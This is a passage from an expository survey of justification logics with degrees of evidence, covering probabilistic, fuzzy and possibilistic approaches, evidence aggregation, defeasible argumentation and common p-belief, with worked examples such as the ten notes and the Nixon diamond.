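then s:(P≥0.9(A → B)) and t:(P≥0.9 A) imply ((c·s)·t):(P≥0.8 B). The degree now belongs to the claim, and ordinary application does the rest.

According to *The Complexity of Non-Iterated Probabilistic Justification Logic* (Kokkinis 2018), deciding whether a formula is a theorem of PJ is, under standard assumptions about the constant specification, complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as it is for J. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Justification Logic* (Kokkinis 2018) shows that deciding whether a formula of PPJ can be true is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as recognising the theorems of S4.

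### Ten notes and one joke

Suppose a neighbour has left Zoe ten notes about the farm. Exactly one is a joke, and each is equally likely to be the joke. A serious note is evidence for what the neighbour wrote in it, and the joke is evidence for nothing. Let A be "the gate is open" and B "the dog can get into the yard". The neighbour wrote in note s that if the gate is open, the dog can get into the yard, and in note t that the gate is open.

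Each note is evidence with probability 0.9. Zoe's argument from s and t works unless one of them is the joke, so it works in eight cases out of ten. In the other two cases, nothing requires s·t to be evidence for B. The probability of (s·t):B can therefore be as low as 0.8. The product rule gives 0.81, so it is wrong here.

The product would be right if two neighbours had each left ten notes, including one joke, and Zoe had picked s at random from one pile and t at random from the other. Both notes would be serious in 9 × 9 = 81 of the 100 equally likely combinations. If the neighbour had instead written both claims in a single note x, then x·x would be evidence for B whenever x was serious, which has probability 0.9.

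Kokkinis and colleagues prove the product rule only on the assumption that s:(A → B) and t:A are independent, and they point out that Milnikel assumes this tacitly. The first part of their proof, which does not need independence, uses the application axiom to show that (s·t):B is true at every world where s:(A → B) and t:A are both true. If these two have probabilities p and q, both are true with probability at least p + q − 1, because the probability that at least one is true cannot exceed 1. The probability of (s·t):B is therefore also at least p + q − 1, which is 0.8 when p and q are both 0.9.

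The error in the example is small, but it grows with the length of the argument. An argument that uses all ten notes must rely on the joke, so the laws of probability guarantee nothing about it, but the product rule would still assign it a degree of about 0.35.

Lurie reports that Milnikel suggests using the minimum instead of the product when independence may fail, and considers this consistent with probability theory. But the minimum of two events' probabilities is the highest probability that both can occur together, so it is an even less reliable lower bound than the product. For the argument from all ten notes, the minimum would be 0.9.

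Dependence can also make the product too low. Lurie's example is a zoo where an apparent zebra might be a disguised mule and an apparent tapir might be a pig. Learning that one animal was fake would make it much more likely that the other was too. The probability that both are genuine is therefore higher than the product.

### Degrees of truth

Ghari thinks that a logic of uncertain justifications should not rest on classical logic, in which every formula is simply true or false. In a fuzzy logic, formulas have truth values from 0 to 1, and an operation called a *t-norm* determines the value of a conjunction. If the two parts have values x and y, the standard t-norms give:

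- **Łukasiewicz:** x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative
- **Gödel:** the smaller of x and y
- **Product:** x × y

An implication F → G has value 1 if G is at least as true as F.

The formulas look the same as in J, but t:F itself now has a truth value. The models are Fitting models in which accessibility is still all-or-nothing but evidence has degrees. The value of t:F at a world is the t-norm of the degree to which t is admissible evidence for F there and the lowest value of F at any accessible world. For application, the degree of s·t for B must be at least the t-norm of the degrees of s for A → B and t for A. In the example, this guarantees a degree of at least 0.8 under the Łukasiewicz t-norm, 0.9 under the Gödel t-norm and 0.81 under the product t-norm.

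Ghari uses rational Pavelka logic to write degrees into the formulas. This logic extends Łukasiewicz's logic with a constant for every rational number from 0 to 1. In it, t:^r F is short for "r implies t:F", which is fully true exactly when the value of t:F is at least r.

The main theorem is a graded form of completeness. The lowest value that F can have when a given set of assumptions is fully true equals the least upper bound of the values r for which one can prove "r implies F" from those assumptions. Ghari's proof fails for evidence that is less than fully convincing, because t:F may then have a lower value in his model than it should. But the theorem is correct, and one can prove it with single-world models, where the value of t:F is the degree of the evidence. Ghari left completeness open for the weakest of his logics, which is sound for all continuous t-norms.

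He also states that all of Milnikel's principles hold in the Pavelka version, but he replaces the product in the application axiom with the Łukasiewicz rule. The original axiom is not always fully true. If s·t is evidence for B to degree exactly 0.8, then the statement "the degree is at least 0.81" has the value 0.99.

These logics suit vague claims well. Lurie quotes a later example of Ghari's in which someone goes to their nephew Mark's fourth birthday party and sees that he is a child. One second later, the observation is still evidence that Mark is a child, and the same seems true after each further second. But it is no longer evidence of this when Mark is 35. Lurie points out that the observer can remain certain of Mark's age throughout, and that only the word "child" causes the difficulty.

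Approaches that give t:F a single value are less suitable when evidence can be weak for several reasons at once, because the value does not distinguish vagueness from weak support. If t:F has the value 0.9, t may be fully convincing evidence that a hazy sky is fairly sunny, or evidence of degree 0.9 that a clear sky is sunny.

### The weakest link

Fan and Liau start from graded modal logics that can express how certain an agent is of F, but not why. They add evidence terms to record the reasons. Their semantics comes from possibility theory, which grades how possible each world is instead of dividing a total probability of 1 among the worlds. At least one world must be fully possible, with degree 1. The certainty of a claim is 1 minus the degree of the most possible world where the claim is false.

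Suppose that A → B and A are both certain to degree 0.9. Then any world where either is false has a degree of possibility of at most 0.1. In any world where B is false, A or A → B is false too, so B is certain to at least degree 0.9. In general, the conclusion is at least as certain as the less certain premise.

The number of premises makes no difference, so an argument from a hundred premises of degree 0.9 still has degree 0.9. For the ten notes this would be absurd, because the risks of relying on a joke add up. It makes more sense if the degrees only rank possibilities from less to more far-fetched. Someone may find it equally far-fetched that the town clock is wrong and that the train timetable is out of date, without knowing how often either happens. Possibility theory then treats "at least one of them is wrong" as no less far-fetched than either.

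### Support above a threshold

In Lurie's pr-LP, each term supports every claim to some degree, and a single term's degrees must obey the laws of probability. If c supports A to degree 0.7, it supports ¬A to degree 0.3. If s supports F → G to degree p and t supports F to degree q, then their application s·t supports G to at least degree p + q − 1. Facts about the world, as opposed to claims about evidence, are either true or false.

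A model also has a threshold k. An agent knows F, in Lurie's sense, if some term supports F to at least degree k. Lurie leaves open what sets the threshold. Keith DeRose holds that it depends on the conversation, Jason Stanley that it depends on the knower's situation, and Timothy Williamson that it is the same for everyone.

Suppose that the threshold k is 0.85. Both premises in the example exceed it, but s·t is guaranteed to support B only to degree 0.8. Lurie's conditions therefore do not ensure that someone who knows A → B and A also knows B, because two small risks can add up to a larger one. Dretske rejected this kind of closure for a different reason, namely remote possibilities like painted mules.

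The lottery paradox shows why one might accept this result. Suppose an agent believes whatever has a probability above 0.99. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the agent believes of each ticket that it will lose. If belief is closed under conjunction, the agent also believes that no ticket will win, despite knowing that one will.

To represent this in PPJ, Kokkinis and two colleagues add an operation pb, which turns evidence t that F has a probability of at least 0.99 into evidence pb(t) for F. Application can then combine the evidence about all 1,000 tickets into evidence that none will win, provided that the agent has evidence for the logical axioms involved. Kokkinis describes their solution as restricting which axioms are justified. This blocks the conclusion, but the agent then lacks evidence for an unobjectionable principle of logic.

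In pr-LP, the degrees fall instead. Suppose the rules of the lottery support "this ticket will lose" to degree 0.999 for each ticket. They then support the claim that n particular tickets will all lose to degree at least 1 − n/1,000. With a threshold of 0.99, the agent can know that any ten particular tickets will all lose, but this bound doesn't guarantee the same for eleven.

A drawback of this treatment is that pr-LP has a class of models but no known axioms. One can calculate what follows in a given model but cannot derive the logic's theorems step by step, as one can in the other logics.

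### The usual axioms with degrees

Lurie requires factivity only for evidence of degree 1, because if evidence of every degree were factive, even evidence of degree 0.01 would guarantee that the claim it supports is true.

The principle makes more sense for doubtful evidence. Suppose we build PJ on JT, which has factivity, instead of J. Then t:F → F has probability 1, so P≥r(t:F) implies P≥r F. If the smudged bulletin is evidence of sunshine with probability 0.9, and real evidence is never wrong, the chance of sunshine is at least 90%.

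In Ghari's fuzzy logics, factivity means that t:F is never truer than F. Ghari shows that it holds if every world is accessible from itself. Factivity is reasonable for a vague claim, such as the claim that a hazy sky is sunny, because fully convincing evidence makes t:F exactly as true as F. But if F is completely false, t:F must have the value 0, so factivity rules out fairly good evidence for a false claim.

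**Inspection.** When justifications have degrees, inspection can concern whether t is evidence for F or how strong that evidence is. PJ can express only the first, as !t:(t:F), and guarantees it only for constants and the axioms they support. Adding the general inspection axiom to the lower layer would make !t at least as likely to be evidence for t:F as t is to be evidence for F. Expressing evidence about the strength of t requires a formula such as s:(P≥0.9(t:F)), which belongs to PPJ. Ghari left inspection to future work.

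In pr-LP, if t supports F to at least the threshold, !t must support t:F to at least the threshold too. Lurie first required the two degrees to be equal but found no philosophical reason for this. He notes that one can drop inspection to suit philosophers who deny that people who know something always know that they know it. The constants then need the longer chains that other logics without inspection use.

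Milnikel, Kokkinis and colleagues, and Ghari all keep the usual principle for sum, so s+t is at least as good as the better of s and t. The principle does not answer the earlier objection about the photograph of Lincoln. If the photograph is evidence of degree 0.9 that he was tall, the photograph together with the photographer's confession is still evidence of at least degree 0.9.

In pr-LP, sum causes a more serious problem. Suppose that b supports A to degree 0.7 and c supports ¬A to degree 0.7. If b+c supported each claim to that degree, its degrees would violate the laws of probability. Lurie tries to prevent this by stating the sum condition only for pairs of claims that have no subformula in common. This restriction has no effect, because every term gives every claim some degree, even if it is 0. One can therefore pair A with an unrelated claim Q and conclude that b+c supports A to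 at least degree 0.7, then pair ¬A with Q and conclude the same about ¬A. As written, the definition thus rules out evidence that conflicts in this way. Lurie also allows sum to be left out, which solves the problem.

Internalization is preserved better than the other properties. If every axiom has a constant of degree 1, then every theorem has a term of degree 1 in Milnikel's logic and in the Pavelka version of Ghari's logic. In PJ, every theorem of J has a term that is evidence for it with probability 1. The theorems about probability have no terms, because in PJ an evidence term cannot precede a probability statement.

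Kokkinis and colleagues also prove a version with assumptions. Suppose a conclusion follows in J from several assumptions, and the probability is at least r that the agent's evidence for all of them is good. Then some term built from that evidence is evidence for the conclusion with probability at least r. Logical steps never lower the probability, so in the example of the notes, Zoe loses certainty only because she relies on two notes instead of one.

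Fan and Liau prove completeness for the possibilistic logic, and also a realization theorem that connects it with a graded modal logic as LP is connected with S4. Ghari leaves open whether realization holds for his fuzzy logics. Lurie argues that the modal counterpart of pr-LP is K4 rather than S4, since only evidence that is certain guarantees truth. He sketches how one might prove realization but does not carry out the proof.

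## Combining uncertain and conflicting evidence

In the example of the ten notes, two notes that were each serious with probability 0.9 supported a conclusion with probability 0.8, 0.81 or 0.9, depending on how the jokes were distributed. A rule that uses only the two numbers has to assume the worst case, 0.8. In *On Aggregating Probabilistic Evidence*, Artemov (2016) combines the evidence before calculating the probability.

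### Three notes about a gate

Artemov starts with a database of claims. Each claim has a source, which he treats as an event that guarantees the claim. To find out how probable a further claim X must be:

1. Find every set of claims in the database that entails X.
2. For each set, take the event that all its sources are good.
3. Take the event that this happens for at least one of the sets. Its probability is the best lower bound for the probability of X.

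Here st denotes the event that s and t are both good, and s∪t denotes the event that at least one of them is. For example, Zoe might have three notes. Note s reads "If the gate is open, the dog can get into the yard" (A → B). Note t reads "The gate is open" (A), and note u reads "The dog can get into the yard" (B). Serious notes are always true.

B follows from s and t together, and also from u alone. Any larger set of notes containing either of these sets also entails B, but it adds nothing, because if all its notes are serious, so are those in the smaller set. The aggregated evidence for B is therefore st∪u.

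If each note is serious with probability 0.9, the probability of st∪u still depends on where the notes came from:

| Origin of the notes | Probability of st∪u |
|---|---|
| All three claims are in one letter, which is either serious or a joke | 0.9 |
| Three neighbours wrote one note each and joke independently | 0.981 |
| One neighbour wrote ten notes, including these three, and exactly one of the ten is a joke | 1 |

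In the last case, B is certain. If u is the joke, then s and t are serious and B follows from them; otherwise, B follows from u. Someone who knew only the three degrees could not guarantee more than 0.9.

In PJ, it is uncertain whether u is evidence for B. Here u:B is certain, because it means only that B is true if u is serious, but it is uncertain whether u is serious.

The operation st obeys the application axiom. It also does the work of sum, because whatever s guarantees, s and t together guarantee as well. The operation s∪t is more demanding and has the axiom

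> (s:F ∧ t:F) → (s∪t):F

The method can also handle contradictory claims. Suppose bulletin s forecasts sunshine (F) and bulletin t forecasts no sunshine (¬F). They cannot both be right, so st is an impossible event. It counts as evidence for every claim, but it never raises a lower bound because its probability is 0. If s is good with probability 0.6 and t with probability 0.3, then F has a probability of at least 0.6 and ¬F of at least 0.3. The chance of sunshine is therefore between 60% and 70%.

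These probabilities must already take the conflict into account. Suppose someone trusts two independent bulletins to degree 0.9 each, then finds that they disagree. The bulletins cannot both be good, so the probability that any given one is good falls to about 0.47.

### Probability on sets of worlds

In a subset model, an evidence term stands for a set of worlds, so a probability measure on the worlds gives each term a probability. Lehmann and Studer use this to include Artemov's method in their semantics.

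For the ten notes, we need ten worlds with probability 0.1 each, one for each note that might be the joke. If s, t and u are notes 1, 2 and 3, the set for s contains every world except w1, the set for t every world except w2, and the set for u every world except w3. The set for s·t leaves out w1 and w2, so s·t has probability 0.8. Lehmann and Studer add an operation ∪ that takes all the worlds in either set. The set for (s·t)∪u contains all ten worlds, so its probability is 1, as before.

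Here a sum supports everything that either part supports, but it is no more probable than the less probable part. For example, the set for (s·t)+u contains only worlds where all three notes are serious, so its probability is at most 0.7. In most of the logics with degrees, by contrast, a sum is at least as good as the better of its parts.

Lehmann and Studer prove that all the axioms of Artemov's logic are true at the ordinary worlds of their adapted models. Getting the same probabilities as well requires the set for s+t to equal the overlap of the sets for s and t, whereas their definition lets it be smaller. It also requires the impossible worlds to have probability 0. Factivity must be dropped because the adapted models include a term 0 that stands for the empty set and is therefore evidence for everything, including ⊥.

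### A Quaker and a Republican

Artemov's method gives bounds for both sides of a conflict, but it does not tell an agent which side to believe. The standard example is the Nixon diamond, which Vromen takes from the philosopher John Horty. Let P be "Nixon is a pacifist". One piece of evidence, q, is that Nixon is a Quaker, and another, r, is that he is a Republican. Let a be evidence that if he is a Quaker, he is a pacifist, and b evidence that if he is a Republican, he is not. Then

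> (a·q):P and (b·r):¬P

As with the conflicting witnesses, factivity would rule out having both t:P and s:¬P for these two reasons t and s, but J allows it. For example, in a single-world model, the set for t can contain P while the set for s contains ¬P.

By the sum axioms, s+t then supports both P and ¬P, like the combined promises about meeting Jones. Application has a worse result, because s·t is evidence for ⊥. An agent who accepts the axioms of logic can get evidence for anything from that, so Nixon's religion and party would together be evidence that he was born in Paris.

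Such arguments are at least easy to recognise from their terms, since the term for this one contains both s and t. One could ignore every term that combines them, but J has no rule for doing so or for choosing between s and t.

### Reasons that new evidence can defeat

Pandžić (2022), in *A logic of defeasible argumentation*, provides rules for rejecting reasons. An agent starts with a finite set of facts, and reasons about them in JT, where evidence is factive. The agent also has *default rules*, which permit conclusions that usually hold:

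> From t:F, infer (u·t):G, if this is consistent with the evidence so far.

The term u·t is written as if u:(F → G) had been applied to t:F, but u:(F → G) is an assumption behind the rule, not one of the facts. Pandžić calls this assumption the rule's *warrant*, a term he takes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin.

Other reasons can defeat u·t in two ways, which John Pollock distinguished. A *rebuttal* is a reason for ¬G. Since evidence in JT is factive, the agent cannot consistently hold reasons for both G and ¬G, so using either rule blocks the other. An *undercut* is a reason for rejecting the warrant, of the form

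> v:¬[u:(F → G)]

An undercut causes no contradiction. The application axiom leads from u:(F → G) and t:F to (u·t):G, but not back again, so the agent can consistently hold t:F, (u·t):G and the undercut. A separate procedure therefore decides what to accept:

1. Use default rules, in some order, until no further rule applies.
2. Consider sets that consist of the facts and some of the default conclusions. Discard any set that undercuts one of its own reasons.
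3. Keep a set only if it can defend its reasons. Whenever a reason from step 1 undercuts one of them, the set must undercut that reason in turn.
4. Accept a largest set of this kind, over all the possible orders, and everything that follows from it.

Pandžić calls the result a *preferred extension* and proves that there is always at least one.

His main example is a variant of one of Pollock's. An agent sees a table that looks red. Let L be "the table looks red" and R "the table is red", and let a be the evidence for L. A default rule leads from a:L to (u·a):R. Nothing defeats this reason, so the agent accepts that the table is red.

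Then the agent learns that red light is shining into the room. Let I stand for this fact and b for the evidence for it. Another default rule leads from b:I to

> (v·b):¬[u:(L → R)]

After step 1, the evidence contains both the old reason, u·a, and the new one, v·b. A set that contains both undercuts itself, and a set that contains only u·a has nothing that counters v·b. The largest remaining set consists of the facts and v·b. The agent still accepts that the table looks red but no longer accepts that it is red, and does not conclude that it is some other colour.

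Suppose the agent also learns that the factory painted the table white. A third rule gives a reason w·c for ¬R, where c is the evidence about the factory. This reason rebuts u·a, and u·a would rebut it in return, but v·b has already defeated u·a. The only preferred extension therefore contains v·b and w·c, and the agent concludes that the table is not red.

The structure of the terms determines which reasons an undercut defeats. If the agent infers from the table's colour that it matches the curtains, the reason has the form k·(u·a), which contains u, so v·b defeats it too. But if the agent learns that the red light came on only after they had looked at the table, this could undercut v·b and restore u·a.

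Undercutting also fits the photographer's letter about Lincoln. The letter casts doubt on the inference from the photograph to Lincoln's height, without being evidence that he was short. An agent who accepts the letter stops accepting the photograph as a reason, so there is no accepted reason for the sum axioms to extend.

In the Nixon diamond, the two default conclusions rebut each other, and nothing undercuts either. There are two preferred extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. Pandžić's logic does not determine which to accept, but each is consistent, so neither contains evidence for arbitrary claims.

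In *Reifying Default Reasons in Justification Logic* (2019), Pandžić compares this approach with Raymond Reiter's default logic, which has no evidence terms. A crosswind of 35 knots at an airport is a reason to think a flight has been delayed. But another airline's plane of the same type has left on time. This suggests there is an alternative runway, which undercuts the first reason. In Reiter's logic, the rule about crosswinds has to include the exception in advance, by applying only if one can consistently assume there is no alternative runway. Pandžić's rule does not have to list its exceptions, because a later rule can attack its warrant by name.

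A stricter standard than the preferred extension would require the accepted set to defeat every reason it leaves out, but such a set does not always exist. In another of Pollock's examples, Robert says that the elephant beside him is pink, but he has a condition that makes him unreliable around pink elephants. If we believe him, we have a reason not to rely on him. His testimony defeats itself, and there may be no other reason that defeats it.

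Pandžić later added attacks on an argument's premises in *Structured argumentation dynamics*. But defeat in the 2022 logic has no degrees. A default rule based on a rumour about the lighting undercuts u·a as completely as one based on a look at the lamp. Artemov's method does assign probabilities, but it has no way for one source to attack another's reasoning.

### The same degree at every level

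With several agents, doubt can also accumulate through the levels of common knowledge. If each level of "everybody has evidence that" multiplies the degree by 0.9, the degree falls to about 0.35 after ten levels and approaches zero as more are added. The two generals face this problem when they rely on acknowledgements. If each message arrives with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row arrive is also about 0.35.

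In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed *common p-belief*, which avoids this. F is common p-belief if everybody believes F to degree at least p, everybody believes to degree at least p that everybody does, and so on, with the same p at every level. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) defines it without these levels. An event is *p-self-evident* if, whenever it occurs, every agent gives it a probability of at least p. F is common p-belief if a p-self-evident event is occurring that guarantees that everybody gives F a probability of at least p.

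Suppose that general G sends one message, which arrives with probability 0.9, and nobody sends an acknowledgement. If the message arrives, H is certain that it has, and G assigns its arrival a probability of 0.9. The arrival is therefore 0.9-self-evident, so whenever it occurs, it is common 0.9-belief. The degree does not fall from level to level, because the possible loss of this one message is the only source of uncertainty at every level.

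*A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (Tomović, Ognjanović and Doder, 2019) adopts a stricter definition, used by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, for its operator C^r. At each level, everybody must give a probability of at least r to the conjunction of F and the previous level. To see the difference, let F be "the weather will be clear". G has a forecast that gives F a probability of 0.9, and sends the forecast to H. The message arrives with probability 0.9, whatever the weather, and without it H would not expect clear weather.

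If the message arrives, F is common 0.9-belief in Monderer and Samet's sense, since both generals give F a probability of 0.9 and G gives the same probability to the message arriving. But the degree is only 0.81 in Fagin and Halpern's sense, because G gives a probability of 0.81 to the weather being clear and H being well informed. If an attack succeeds only when the weather is clear and H joins in, 0.81 is the relevant probability for G. Tomović and colleagues report that Fagin and Halpern considered their definition more suitable for problems like the coordinated attack.

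Common p-belief approximates common knowledge. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same probabilities, learn different things, and have common knowledge of the probabilities they now give to an event, then those probabilities are equal. Monderer and Samet, and later Zvika Neeman, showed that if the two people have only common p-belief about these probabilities, the probabilities can differ by at most 1 − p. If p is 0.9, one person might give an event a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.7, but not 0.8.

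Pacuit and Yang ask how much of this depends on probability. They replace probabilities with *plausibility values*, which need only a highest value, a lowest value and an ordering that may leave some values incomparable. This is enough to define common belief to a given degree. The result about disagreement also requires an operation like addition, so that the difference between two values makes sense. It further requires either a suitable operation like multiplication or two conditions that make certain plausibilities comparable. When a model of belief does not meet these requirements, the result typically fails or becomes trivial.

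A logic with evidence terms could therefore grade common evidence without treating the degrees as probabilities. Fan and Liau's logic, for example, already has ordered degrees of certainty. Whether agents with such evidence must nearly agree is a separate question.

### Giving degrees to common evidence

No published logic seems to assign degrees to evidence for common knowledge, although several come close. *Graded Distributed Belief* (2025) even has degrees for groups, but it models what a group believes when its members pool their graded beliefs, not what is common among them.

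| Source | Evidence terms | Degrees | Notion for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explicit Evidence Systems with Common Knowledge* | yes | no | common knowledge |
| Kokkinis, on PJ | yes | yes | none |
| Tomović and colleagues | no | yes | common knowledge |
| *Graded Distributed Belief* | no | yes | pooled belief |

Filling the gap would require deciding what degree to give ind(t,s). This term needs common evidence t for the general step "whenever F is true, s is everybody's evidence for F". If s has degree q and t has degree p, multiplying the degrees again at every level would give ind(t,s) degree 0 unless p and q were both 1.

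If we read the degrees as probabilities, common p-belief suggests a better answer. When t is certain, F is a q-self-evident event, so ind(t,s) can have degree q. For the generals' single message, q is 0.9.

When t is uncertain, we must assume that the general step is true, because common evidence of degree below 1 is not factive. On Fagin and Halpern's definition, each agent gives a probability of at least p to the conjunction of the step and all its levels of common belief, and a probability of at least q to F. Each agent therefore gives a probability of at least p + q − 1 to that conjunction together with F, which makes the whole a self-evident event of that degree. So ind(t,s) can have degree p + q − 1 at every level. On Monderer and Samet's definition, the agents may doubt the step and the common belief in it separately, so the same argument guarantees only 2p + q − 2. If p is 0.95 and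 q is 0.9, the two results are 0.85 and 0.8.

The logic would also have to represent how the agents' sources depend on one another. Suppose two agents have evidence x₁ and x₂, each good with probability 0.9. As with Zoe's notes, the probability that both are good is 0.9 if they come from the same newspaper, but only 0.81 if they come from two independent ones. Artemov's method would distinguish these cases, because it would treat a shared newspaper as a single event. But in LP_h^C the agents have separate variables, so x₁ and x₂ look the same whether they stand for one newspaper or two. The logic would need either shared variables or a joint probability for all the agents' evidence.

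If knowledge requires evidence above a threshold, as in Lurie's logic, one has to say whose threshold counts. Even with a single threshold, closure can fail for a group as it can for one agent, so the group could have common knowledge of F → G and of F but not of G.

The threshold may also vary from person to person. Suppose H is willing to act on a probability of 0.85 but G, who has more to lose, requires 0.95. When the single message arrives, its arrival is common 0.9-belief. H is certain that it arrived, but G gives this a probability of only 0.9 and stays in camp. If H knows how cautious G is, H will not attack either. A messenger who gets through 95% of the time would meet G's threshold, and they could then attack together.
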